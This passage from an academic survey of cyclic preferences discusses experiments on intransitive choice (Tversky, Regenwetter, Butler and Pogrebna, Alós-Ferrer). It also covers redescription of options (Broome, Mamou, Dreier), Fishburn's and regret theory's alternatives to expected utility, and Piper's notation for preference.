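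The self-torturer does the same with pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore think the shortcut can be rational, since it saves effort and usually does no harm. But he has good reason to distrust it here, so they suggest that he compare every setting with setting 0, in an order that keeps similar settings apart, and ask how much money the difference is worth to him. He might value setting 11, which comes with $110,000, at $60,000 more than setting 0, and setting 749, which comes with $7.49 million, at $50,000 less than setting 0. Each setting gets a single number, so the resulting ranking must be transitive. He can then repeat the comparisons with setting 1,000 as the baseline and, where the answers conflict, decide which he trusts more.

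This is a good reply to anyone who reaches the spectrum judgments by disregarding small differences in intensity. It works less well against someone who has considered those differences. She may give full weight to the fact that the second pain is slightly milder than the torture and still think that twice as long in nearly the same agony is worse. Learning that people often use shortcuts would not change her mind.

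A defender of transitivity must therefore reject one of her judgments on other grounds. The defender could say that the hangnail really is worse, and that we think otherwise because nobody can imagine a period as long as nine million years. Or the defender could say that at some step the drop in intensity matters more than the doubling, but that we can't tell which step because of vagueness, as Elson says about the self-torturer. But Temkin has argued that rational cycles do not depend on vagueness, and Andreou finds his arguments forceful.

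Both options are harder to accept than the advice that Fred should reconsider his lunch. Temkin argues that the relevant factors change, which would make the cycle rational. Broome argues that the logic of comparatives makes "worse than" transitive, which would mean that at least one of the judgments is false. Broome's view seems more plausible, because "worse overall" is already supposed to take every relevant factor into account. But she may have no good reason to think any particular judgment is the false one. Until she finds one, it can be reasonable for her to keep each of them, even though they cannot all be true.

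## Experiments on whether people have cyclic preferences

Experimenters have to infer people's preferences from their choices, whereas philosophers can stipulate what Mr S and the self-torturer prefer. People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Suppose someone ranks a above b and b above c, but through tiredness or carelessness takes the lower-ranked option one time in five. If she chooses once from each pair, her choices will form a cycle 16 per cent of the time, even though her preferences are transitive.

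Psychologists deal with this by repeating each choice many times. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counts a person as preferring x to y if she chooses x more than half the time. If P(x, y) is the probability that she chooses x over y, his test is

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity. Someone with a fixed ranking satisfies it as long as she chooses against that ranking less than half the time on every pair. Several earlier experiments had found no significant violations. Tversky thought experimenters were unlikely to find any without a theory that predicted where they would occur, so he designed his options around a rule that produces cycles.

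### Tversky's gambles

Each of his five gambles paid a sum of money with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble gave the payoff as a number but showed the odds only as the black part of a disc. Participants could easily compare payoffs, but they could not clearly see small differences in the odds or calculate expected values.

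Tversky expected some of them to follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. One criterion takes priority, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary, but small differences on it count as no difference. Here a person goes by the odds unless they are nearly equal, in which case she goes by the payoff. Suppose she ignores differences in the odds of up to 2/24:

- Between a and c, the odds differ by 2/24, so she takes a for its higher payoff.
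- Between c and e, the odds again differ by 2/24, so she takes c for its higher payoff.
- Between a and e, the odds differ by 4/24, so she takes e for its better odds.

Her preferences are a ≻ c, c ≻ e and e ≻ a.

Tversky tested eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten pairs a total of 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction he had predicted, and by his calculation five of the violations were statistically significant. One participant chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent of the time, but e over a 85 per cent of the time.

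Because Tversky selected participants who were likely to have cyclic preferences, we cannot use his experiment to estimate how common cycles are. He also gave a single session to 36 other students, and 13 of them met the criterion he had used for selection. When he made the differences in the odds larger, only six did. In a second experiment, which used profiles of college applicants instead of gambles, 31 per cent of the selected participants' triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if weak stochastic transitivity held.

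A person can also have cyclic preferences without ignoring anything. Tversky considered people who compare two options one criterion at a time, give each difference a weight, and add up the weights. He proved that with three or more criteria, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if every weight is proportional to the difference. With two criteria, the weights need not be proportional, but they must grow in the same way on both, and Fred's weights for price and taste do not.

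### Rankings that change from day to day

Tversky's test assumes that a person's preferences stay the same throughout and that any departure from them is error. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reject this assumption. They describe a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places each time they meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive every day. The cycle appears only when Jim adds up the days, just as majority voting can produce a cycle from three voters with transitive preferences.

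Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different model of a transitive person. Whenever she chooses, she has some transitive ranking, but the ranking may change between choices. P(x, y) is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. This allows Jim's adviser to violate weak stochastic transitivity, but it doesn't allow everything. Another student's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time. His rankings can depart from that order on at most 10 per cent of occasions for each pair, so at least 80 per cent of them put the alumni centre first and the coffee shop last. He must then choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time. In fact he does so only 70 per cent of the time, so changing rankings cannot explain his choices. The general condition,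 called the triangle inequality, is

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

With five options there are 20 such inequalities, and together they capture everything the model implies.

Tversky's participant with the cycle among a, c and e breaks six of them, but the test gives a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily account for the violations. Regenwetter and colleagues find a significant violation in only one of the eight participants. Iverson and Falmagne had shown in 1985 that, even by Tversky's own standard, just one of his violations was significant once they corrected his statistics. In the two decades before 2011, other works cited Tversky more than 600 times but the correction fewer than 25 times.

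Regenwetter and colleagues also reconsidered 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, and found four significant violations of the model, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using his gambles at modern prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Each student chose from every pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the model significantly, both from the same student.

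This is good evidence that most people's choices among such gambles are compatible with transitive rankings, but weaker evidence that people do not have cyclic preferences, because someone who has them can pass the test. Suppose a person always prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, but chooses against her preference one time in three. She will choose exactly as Jim's adviser does. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a model with intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but prefer their own model because it is simpler.

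A person with transitive preferences can also fail the test. The second adviser might have a fixed ranking, with the alumni centre first and the coffee shop last, and make mistakes on 10, 10 and 30 per cent of the respective choices. It would be odd for him to make the most mistakes on the pair furthest apart in his ranking, but it is possible. So we cannot always tell from choice frequencies alone whether someone has cyclic preferences.

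### Cycles that people repeat

If cycles come from noise, people should rarely repeat the same one. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) tested this with 100 students at the University of Warwick. Its lotteries come from a mathematical puzzle about three portfolios. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A will probably pay more than B, and B more than C, but C will pay more than A with probability 5/9.

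Students faced 11 sets of three lotteries, chose from every pair, and did so again after a break. One set was a control of a more familiar kind, and only 6 per cent of the patterns of choice in it were cyclic. In the other ten, the average was about 26 per cent. The highest rate came from these three lotteries, in which each prize is equally likely:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

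Students made cyclic choices 59 per cent of the time in the first round and 60 per cent in the second. Most of the cycles, including all 59 in the first round and 42 in the second, had Y chosen over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Someone who drew a new transitive ranking for every choice could produce a cycle in any one direction at most (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of the time.

The repeated patterns are stronger evidence. With these lotteries, 26 students made the same cycle in both rounds and only five repeated a transitive pattern. If people had transitive rankings and made independent mistakes on less than half their choices, at least as many should have repeated a transitive pattern as a cyclic one. Over all ten sets, the students who answered more consistently averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others. If noise were the main cause of the cycles, the more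 consistent students should have had fewer.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports that Michael Birnbaum has since argued that a combination of changing rankings and errors could explain these choices. That is plausible for most of the lottery sets, because 249 of the 366 patterns that students repeated were transitive, but it is less plausible for X, Y and Z.

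The puzzle about the portfolios does not explain the cycles. A student who always took the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, but most students chose in the reverse direction. The cycles also depend on the exact prizes. When Butler and Pogrebna changed X's lowest prize from £3 to £5 and Z's prizes to £30, £3 and £3, the average rate of cycles fell from about 60 per cent to 21 per cent. They had chosen the original set partly because 19 of 27 people made cyclic choices over it in a pilot. Their experiment shows that certain lotteries reliably produce cycles, but it does not show that people often face such lotteries.

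Butler and Pogrebna also had the students rank all three lotteries, using the payment rule that Savage credits to Wallis. Y came first in 48.5 per cent of the rankings, but in direct choices students took Y over Z only 35.5 per cent of the time. Since anyone who ranks Y first ranks it above Z, no mixture of transitive rankings fits both figures. Part of the explanation may be that no ranking can represent a cycle. Seeing X may also have changed how students compared Y with Z. That effect would support Levy's objection that a person's preferences between pairs may not settle what she prefers when all three are available.

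### Using the time people take

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use the time a person takes to make each choice as evidence. Many experiments have found that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option than when they are close to indifferent.

Their model gives each pair a strength of preference v(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x and negative if she prefers y. If she has a utility function u, v(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), but the model does not require one, so it allows cycles. (Regret theory, which predicts cycles of certain kinds, is a special case.) Each time she chooses, the model adds noise that averages zero to v(x, y). She takes x if the total is positive and y if it is negative, and the further the total is from zero, the faster she decides.

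The example of Jim's adviser shows how response times help. Suppose the nearest place is worth 2 to her, the next 1 and the furthest 0. When she compares the alumni centre with the library, the difference is +1 on Monday, −2 on Wednesday and +1 on Friday. She chooses the alumni centre twice as often as the library, but the average difference is zero. If she chooses faster when her preference is stronger, she will choose the library faster than she chooses the alumni centre. Measuring her response times would therefore keep a researcher from concluding, from her choices alone, that she prefers the alumni centre.

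Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers x to y, whatever the noise is like, if for every length of time t she makes at least as many choices of x within t as choices of y within t. If Pₜ(x, y) is the probability that she chooses x over y and takes no longer than t, the condition is

Pₜ(x, y) ≥ Pₜ(y, x) for every t.

The preference is strict if the inequality is strict for some t. If this test finds a cycle, transitive preferences cannot explain it, even if the person's utilities change from choice to choice. Average utilities put the options in a single order, so the average differences between them must add up to zero around any loop.

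They applied the method to two existing sets of choices between lotteries. As a rough first check, they calculated the share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity in which every choice was faster than the person's median response time. The share was 54 per cent in one data set and 90 per cent in the other. Noise should mostly affect slow choices, so it does not easily explain these fast violations. Using the full method, they conclude that a substantial proportion of all the violations come from real cycles in people's preferences. In the typical cycle, people accept a series of small cuts in the payoff for slightly better odds, then give up all the improvement in the odds for one large increase in the payoff. Tversky's participants did the reverse, choosing higher payoffs in the small steps and better odds in the large one.

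The evidence from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, which they call conclusive, depends on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. A person may also decide quickly because she has checked only one criterion, rather than because her preference is strong. Still, their method rules out far more transitive explanations than any test based on choices alone. Their evidence, together with the cycles that students repeated in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, makes it likely that some people have stable cyclic preferences over some lotteries.

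It is less clear which rule produces cyclic preferences. Birnbaum (2010) tested Tversky's rule, the lexicographic semiorder, along with several variants, and found that few people's choices fit any of them. Tversky's rule looks sensible and can produce a cycle, but it is not a good general account of how people choose between gambles.

### Stable cycles and rational ones

Davidson suspected that an apparent cycle shows we have misread someone, but repeated cycles make this harder to maintain. Tversky's participants partly resembled the imagined Mr S, who repeats his cycle every month and stands by it. They kept up their cyclic choices for five weeks, and one of them explained that he took the higher payoff when the odds were close and the better odds when they were not. But he did not think this could lead to intransitive choices, and most participants said people are and should be transitive.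 When Tversky showed a participant in the second experiment his own cycle, the participant replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky doubted that the behaviour was necessarily irrational. Like Voorhoeve and Binmore, he thought that a shortcut could be worth using for the effort it saves. He pointed out that people who use shortcuts assume the world is not designed to exploit them, whereas his experiments were. This defends using the shortcut, but not the preferences it produces. An employer can sensibly use a quick method to judge applicants and still have reason to reconsider when she learns that it has given her cyclic preferences.

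Veit (2024) argues in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that there is no single true theory of rationality that could show transitivity to be correct or incorrect. In his view, whether to assume transitivity depends on what a model is for. An economist predicting sales might reasonably ignore a few cycles. But someone who discovers a cycle in her own preferences wants to know whether to change them, and she can't learn that from how many other people have cycles.

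The cycles in these experiments are also poor examples for anyone who thinks that cycles can be rational. Most seem to come from treating small differences in odds or payoffs differently from their sum, as Fred did with the price of his lunch. The harder cases, such as the series of pains from torture to a hangnail, involve people who have thought about every step and still stand by each judgment. These experiments did not test whether anyone's cycle survives such reflection.

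## What cycles mean for expected utility theory

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. If some people have stable cycles, as the experiments suggest, expected utility theorists can keep the transitivity axiom and treat the cycles as mistakes, redescribe the options so that the cycles disappear, or adopt a theory that doesn't require transitivity.

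### Keeping the axiom

Most theorists keep the axiom and tell Mr S to revise at least one of his preferences. Suppose he has to choose a post today and hasn't decided which preference to revise. He can't follow the advice to maximise expected utility, because none of the three posts has a utility for him, and he can't work out the expected utility of a coin toss between two of them either. The theory can guide his choice of post only after he removes the cycle.

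An economist who wants to predict Mr S's choices has a similar problem. She could treat his preferences as transitive, but any strict ranking of the posts would mispredict at least one of his three choices. Economists often tolerate errors of this kind. Veit describes transitivity as an idealisation that many economic models need to derive utilities from preferences. That explains why economists assume transitivity, but it gives Mr S no reason to have transitive preferences.

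### Maurice's fourth option

The best-known example of redescription is in Broome's *Weighing Goods*, and *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines it in detail. In the example, Maurice is planning a holiday and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home.

When someone points out the cycle, Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains in order to stay at home. He would not look like a coward if he turned down Rome. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home. If H(R) is staying at home after turning down Rome, and H(M) is staying at home after turning down the mountains, his preferences are

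H(R) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(M).

This is an ordinary transitive ranking of four options.

Redescription is sometimes clearly right. Mamou gives an example from Sen in which a friend offers a guest two desserts and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When offered both apples, he takes the small one to be polite. His preferences seem to form a cycle only if the description leaves out politeness.

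The difficulty is knowing where to stop. Suppose we may always describe an option partly by what the person turned down to get it. Let a(b) be the full professorship after turning down the associate post, and so on. Mr S's preferences become

a(b) ≻ b(a), b(c) ≻ c(b), c(a) ≻ a(c).

No option now appears in more than one preference, so transitivity places no constraint on his preferences. We could assign a utility of 1 to each redescribed option he takes and 0 to each he turns down. By this method, anyone would maximise utility whatever they chose. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. If every redescription is allowed, no pattern of choices between pairs can violate transitivity.

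### Broome's remedy

Broome suggests two ways to limit redescription. His principle of individuation treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His requirement of indifference lets us distinguish outcomes more freely, but requires a person to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational.

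In Maurice's case, both rules depend on whether looking like a coward is a good reason to prefer H(R) to H(M). If it is, he can keep his four options and his preferences are transitive. If it isn't, the principle of individuation treats H(R) and H(M) as the same option, and his preferences are cyclic again. Under the requirement of indifference, they remain two options, but Maurice must be indifferent between them. He prefers H(R) to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to H(M), so transitivity requires him to prefer H(R) to H(M). He can't meet both requirements without giving up at least one of those three preferences.

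The remedy gives sensible results. Turning down the associate post does not seem to give Mr S a reason to value a professorship differently, so he cannot escape his cycle by redescribing the posts. Gustafsson uses much the same rule to decide which outcomes count as the same in a money pump.

The objection is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require only that a person's preferences fit together, and do not determine which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists find this limit attractive because they agree with David Hume that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Mamou calls their view moderate Humeanism. It permits any preference that is consistent with the person's other preferences and doesn't rest on a false belief.

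Broome uses this to argue against moderate Humeans. They need to limit how outcomes can be redescribed, because otherwise transitivity would rule nothing out. But the limit he proposes would sometimes forbid a particular preference, which they cannot accept. He concludes that they must either allow any pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

### Asking Maurice what he cares about

The philosopher James Dreier replied in 1996 that a Humean can limit redescription by asking what Maurice cares about. Maurice could never face a choice between mountaineering and H(R), because he can turn down Rome only if Rome is on offer, but he can imagine the comparison. If he prefers H(R) to mountaineering, he does distinguish between two ways of staying at home. If he had never noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, Dreier would call him irrational.

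Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Yet she prefers mountaineering to staying at home even if she has turned down Rome, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

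This objection is easy to answer, because Mauricette distinguishes two ways of going to Rome, and we should ask her about those. She ranks Rome after turning down the mountains first, then mountaineering, then home, then Rome after turning down home. If she confirms that she prefers her first-ranked option to staying at home, her explanation passes a test like Maurice's. Mamou says that extending the test would force people to make many impractical comparisons, but we need to ask only about the distinction a person uses to explain her cycle.

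Dreier's test seems a better answer for a Humean than Broome's remedy, because it depends on whether Maurice minds looking like a coward, not on whether he ought to. Transitivity still rules out Mr S's cyclic preferences, since he cares only about rank and salary and not about which posts he has turned down. Someone who really cared about every refusal could choose in any pattern without violating transitivity, but a Humean can say that her concerns are unusual rather than inconsistent. The drawback is that we can no longer tell from people's choices alone whether their preferences are transitive.

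Mamou defends the Humean differently. Decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything that matters to the person. Maurice's preferences are cyclic if the three destinations are all he cares about, but transitive if he also cares about looking like a coward. The two descriptions of his options cannot both be complete. On Mamou's view, choosing between them requires a separate theory of representation, and Broome is wrong to expect moderate Humeans to settle it within decision theory.

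This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't remove Broome's problem. We cannot use transitivity to criticise Maurice until we have chosen a description, so we still need some standard for choosing one. Mamou accepts that an argument against Hume might succeed at that earlier stage.

The problem also remains if we use Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people assign desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of staying at home is then an average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that H(R) is worth 3 to Maurice, Rome 2, mountaineering 1 and H(M) 0. If he stays at home, he thinks it equally likely that he will have turned down Rome or the mountains. Staying at home is then worth

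½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5,

which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. His ranking of the three plain propositions is transitive, yet his choices still form a circle, because when he makes each choice he knows what he is turning down. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory does not tell us whether Maurice is rational either.

### Piper's dilemma about utility

In two chapters of Volume I, both titled *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper raises the problem of emptiness for utility maximisation in general. Piper considers the principle that a rational agent maximises utility whenever she acts, and argues that it is either empty or not universal.

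Followers of Hume put no limits on what a person may want for its own sake. If a man gives away his savings, we can say he values generosity, and if he burns them, we can say he values watching them burn. The principle that people maximise utility then fits everything anyone does, so it explains nothing. If we limit what people may want, we can call some behaviour irrational, but the principle no longer covers all action. Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that we face this choice whether we take utility to be pleasure, a psychoanalytic notion or a pattern of behaviour.

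Piper finds the same dilemma in formal decision theory and restates it in Volume II. The theory keeps consistency but loses universality if it includes the axioms, and remains universal but becomes vacuous if it drops them. Without the axioms, if an observer charitably attributes Mr S's circular choices to a change of mind, no sequence of choices can count against the theory. If the observer instead calls him irrational, the principle of maximising utility doesn't justify that judgement, since choosing in a circle might be what maximises his utility.

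Requiring only acyclicity, as some theorists might, does not avoid the dilemma, because acyclicity still excludes Mr S. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* answers that acyclicity and transitivity are logically equivalent, but on the usual definitions acyclicity is weaker.

#### Utility as a representation

A more serious reply is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents preferences and was never meant to explain them. On this view, Mr S prefers the associate post to the assistant post because of its prestige, not because it has more utility, and a higher utility number would only record that preference. According to *Rationality in Economics*, classical utilitarians expected consumers to maximise a specific utility function, but the theory of revealed preference introduced a much weaker concept of rationality.

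The reply answers a large part of the dilemma. If we hold Mr S's options and preferences fixed, the claim that some utility function represents them is false, and so not empty. A theorist who offers the axioms as a standard does not need the claim to be true of everyone. The axioms can be a standard even for people who violate them, just as the rules of arithmetic apply even to a shopper who adds up her bill wrongly.

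Piper accepts that a theory can explain behaviour by describing an ideal agent whom we should imitate, but she argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that a theory fails if it can explain behaviour only by being normative. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that utility maximisation explains all human action. According to *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, economists hold that physical constraints, beliefs and preferences determine choice. A utility function that only represents preferences adds no further cause. So an economist who says that someone took a job because it maximised her utility is either repeating that she preferred it or making a psychological claim that the theorem does not support.

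The reply also works only if we hold the options and preferences fixed. If we may redescribe the options after each choice, or assume a change of mind whenever we need one, we can find a utility function for any behaviour. Piper's charge of emptiness therefore still applies to a theorist who knows only what people choose. To avoid it, the theorist needs independent evidence of what people care about, such as the answers Dreier would ask Maurice for.

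In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper allows that utility maximisation may be a useful model of financial investment or of buying insurance and lottery tickets. But she objects to philosophers who turn a model of market behaviour into a theory of all rational action.

### Fishburn's utility for pairs

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a theory of choice between lotteries that allows cycles. He replaced the utility of a single option with a function φ of two options. φ(p, q) is positive when the person prefers p to q, negative when she prefers q to p, and zero when she is indifferent. The function has two properties:

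- It is skew-symmetric, which means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Reversing a comparison changes only the sign.
- It is bilinear, which means that we can calculate φ for two lotteries from its values for their prizes. We take every pair of prizes, one from each lottery, and average their values of φ, weighting each pair by the product of the two probabilities.

If pᵢ is the chance of prize xᵢ in lottery p, and qⱼ the chance of prize xⱼ in lottery q, the formula is

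φ(p, q) = Σ pᵢqⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair of prizes.

Expected utility theory is the special case of Fishburn's theory in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Then φ(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus that of q, and preferences cannot cycle. Fishburn's theory also allows values of φ that are not differences between utilities.

For example, suppose Mr S has φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 2 and φ(c, a) = 3. All three are positive, so he has his usual cycle, and his preference for the assistant post over the full one is the strongest. The table gives φ for the post in each row compared with the post in each column.

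| | a (full) | b (associate) | c (assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (full) | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| b (associate) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| c (assistant) | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Mr S prefers some other post to each of these three. But suppose he can roll a die, taking a on a 1 or 2, b on a 3, 4 or 5, and c on a 6. Call this lottery p. We compare it with each post in turn:

- φ(p, a) = (2/6 × 0) + (3/6 × −1) + (1/6 × 3) = 0
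- φ(p, b) = (2/6 × 1) + (3/6 × 0) + (1/6 × −2) = 0
- φ(p, c) = (2/6 × −3) + (3/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 0) = 0

He is indifferent between the die and each post. Because φ is bilinear, he is also indifferent between the die and every lottery over the three posts, so he prefers none of them to it. But if each post had a chance of one third, he would prefer both b and c to the lottery. In this example, the die's chance of each post is proportional to the strength of his preference between the other two. A theorem that von Neumann proved about two-player games guarantees that any finite set of options has at least one such unbeaten lottery.

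Fishburn's theory therefore gives someone with a cycle something to choose, which expected utility theory does not. But Mr S has to give up independence as well as transitivity. He prefers a to b. If we replace half of each with a half chance of c, independence requires him to prefer the lottery between a and c to the lottery between b and c. The formula gives

φ(½a + ½c, ½b + ½c) = ¼(1 − 3 − 2 + 0) = −1,

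so he prefers the lottery between b and c. Some theorists will not mind this, since the Allais choices already made them doubt independence. Others will think it a high price for keeping a cycle.

Mr S also can't use the unbeaten lottery to choose a post if the department head won't accept a decision by die. He might choose b because it loses by the smallest amount, 1 rather than 2 or 3, but that would be an extra rule. Even if he can use the die, he has to accept the post it selects while preferring another.

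This leaves him open to repeated trades, like the holder of Gustafsson's ticket for a randomly drawn post, so Fishburn's theory does not protect him from the exploitation described in *Money-Pump Arguments*. After the roll, he will want to pay the head $25 to swap whichever post he has. Always swapping would give him a, b and c with chances 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6. Before the roll, he is indifferent between these chances and the original ones, so by his own earlier preferences the fee buys him nothing.

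### Regret as a source of cycles

Fishburn's formula does not explain why anyone would have such preferences. Regret theory, proposed in the same year by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, offers one explanation. According to the theory, a person choosing between two gambles thinks about how she will feel when she learns what the one she turned down would have paid. She will feel regret if it would have paid more, and be glad of her choice if it would have paid less.

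Suppose that there are three equally likely states of the world, and that three tickets pay as follows.

| Ticket | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| g | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| h | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose also that a $20 difference matters four times as much to her as a $10 difference, because she strongly dislikes large regrets. Compared with g, f pays $10 less in states 1 and 2 and $20 more in state 3. If each $10 difference counts as 1, the net advantage of f is −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so she prefers f to g. By the same calculation, she prefers g to h and h to f.

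Each ticket gives equal chances of $10, $20 and $30, so expected utility theory requires her to be indifferent between the three tickets. Fishburn's theory does too if we treat the tickets as lotteries, because they are then the same lottery p, and φ(p, p) = 0. Regret theory differs because it compares the tickets state by state. But when the payments of two gambles are statistically independent, so that she can learn nothing about one payment from the other, regret theory and Fishburn's theory use the same formula, and φ(x, y) measures her gladness or regret at having x rather than y.

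A defender of transitivity can redescribe these tickets the way Broome redescribes Maurice's holidays. Getting $10 when the other ticket would have paid $30 is different from getting $10 when it would have paid $20. If the chooser cares about that difference, it belongs in the description of what she gets, and the cycle may disappear. Regret theory can thus record the same concerns as redescription, but it does so by giving up transitivity rather than by distinguishing more options.

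Regret theory and Fishburn's theory have an advantage over unlimited redescription, because a single function has to account for all of a person's choices between gambles. Once we know φ for three prizes, we can predict how she will rank any two independent lotteries over them, and the prediction may be wrong. Among sure options, however, Fishburn's theory is as permissive as unlimited redescription, because every pattern of strict preferences between pairs fits some φ. If Mr S chose only among posts, his choices could not count against the theory.

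### Choosing a model for a purpose

In 1991 Fishburn hoped that research over the next few decades would identify a few general models that could represent the preference patterns most researchers find reasonable. Veit says this has not happened, but he does not think economists have failed. In his view, the many alternatives to expected utility theory suit different purposes.

He supports this with a distinction from the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik. Philosophers and psychologists often judge rationality by how someone reasons. Economists judge it by whether her choices are consistent, and biologists by whether an animal's behaviour maximises its fitness (roughly, its success in reproducing). An animal could be rational in one of these senses but not in another.

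Veit's best example is a 2007 model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues. An animal trying to survive the winter chooses between ways of foraging that offer equally nutritious food but differ in the chance of finding it and the risk of meeting a predator. When the animal is neither full nor starving, the strategy that maximises its fitness includes intransitive choices. Veit agrees with the philosopher Samir Okasha that we should judge the whole strategy rather than each choice.

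The example shows that a biologist should not assume that well-adapted animals always choose transitively. But the biologist still ranks the animals' strategies by fitness, and that ranking is transitive because fitness is a number. Similarly, if Mr S had an overall goal that he could achieve only by choosing in a circle, we could explain his choices by a transitive ranking of strategies. As Davidson and colleagues describe him, he has no such goal.

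Veit's pluralism is most convincing for people who build models to predict or explain behaviour. A psychologist studying regret needs a theory that allows cycles, while an economist predicting sales may not need one. Piper's dilemma matters less to them, because neither claims to explain all action. Piper thinks a theory with restricted scope cannot be the general account of rationality that many philosophers want, and Veit thinks they should stop looking for one.

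Pluralism is less helpful in deciding how to describe an option. Whether Maurice cares about looking like a coward is a fact about him that does not depend on a model's purpose. If he does care, a model with only three options leaves that concern out, even if it is simple enough to be useful to his travel agent.

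## Piper's criteria for a genuine preference

In the third chapter of her second volume, Piper sets out to show in what "precise and formal sense" a cyclic ordering contradicts itself. A theorist who chooses a model for a purpose doesn't have to decide whether it does. But Piper has argued that the principle of maximising utility is either empty or not universal, and she hopes to place utility theory under a more general standard, the consistency that classical logic requires of all thought. The chapter begins with a new notation because she thinks the symbols ≻ and ≽ conceal the attitude they express.

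### Selecting one option and rejecting another

Piper writes P_w(x.~y) for "w strictly prefers x to y". Here w is the chooser, the dot means "and", and the tilde means "not" (in decision theory it usually stands for indifference). So w selects x and rejects y. If Una prefers vegetables to rice, she has a single attitude whose object is "vegetables and not rice".

The letters x and y name options, so "x.~y" is only a phrase, like "this one, not that one", and is neither true nor false. In ordinary logic, "and", "or" and "not" connect sentences. Piper also lets them connect the things a person might choose, and she calls the result a variable term calculus. If Gladys prefers rice and vegetables to stir-fry, for example, we can't infer that she prefers each on its own to stir-fry, because she may want them only in combination. Piper shows this by keeping the combination inside one pair of brackets.

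Piper's notation helps with the difficulty that options, unlike beliefs, can't contradict one another, because it gives preferences a kind of content that can be contradictory. Someone who both selected and rejected the same post in a single comparison would have an attitude with contradictory content, much like a man who believed that a shop was both open and closed.

Piper expects some readers to find "rejects" too strong, and suggests they try telling a jilted lover that preferring someone else did not mean rejecting him. "Selects" is more likely to mislead. She holds that what people pick may not show what they prefer, so we should read "selects" as describing an attitude rather than an act.

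Within one pair of brackets, she allows all the usual rules of inference. Suppose Victor prefers "beans or vegetables" to "beans or rice", where either item in each pair will do. With a for beans, b for vegetables and c for rice, his preference is

P_v[(a v b).~(a v c)],

where v between two letters means "or". Rejecting "a or c" means rejecting both a and c. Victor therefore selects beans or vegetables, but not beans and not rice, which leaves vegetables. Piper concludes that vegetables are what he really prefers.

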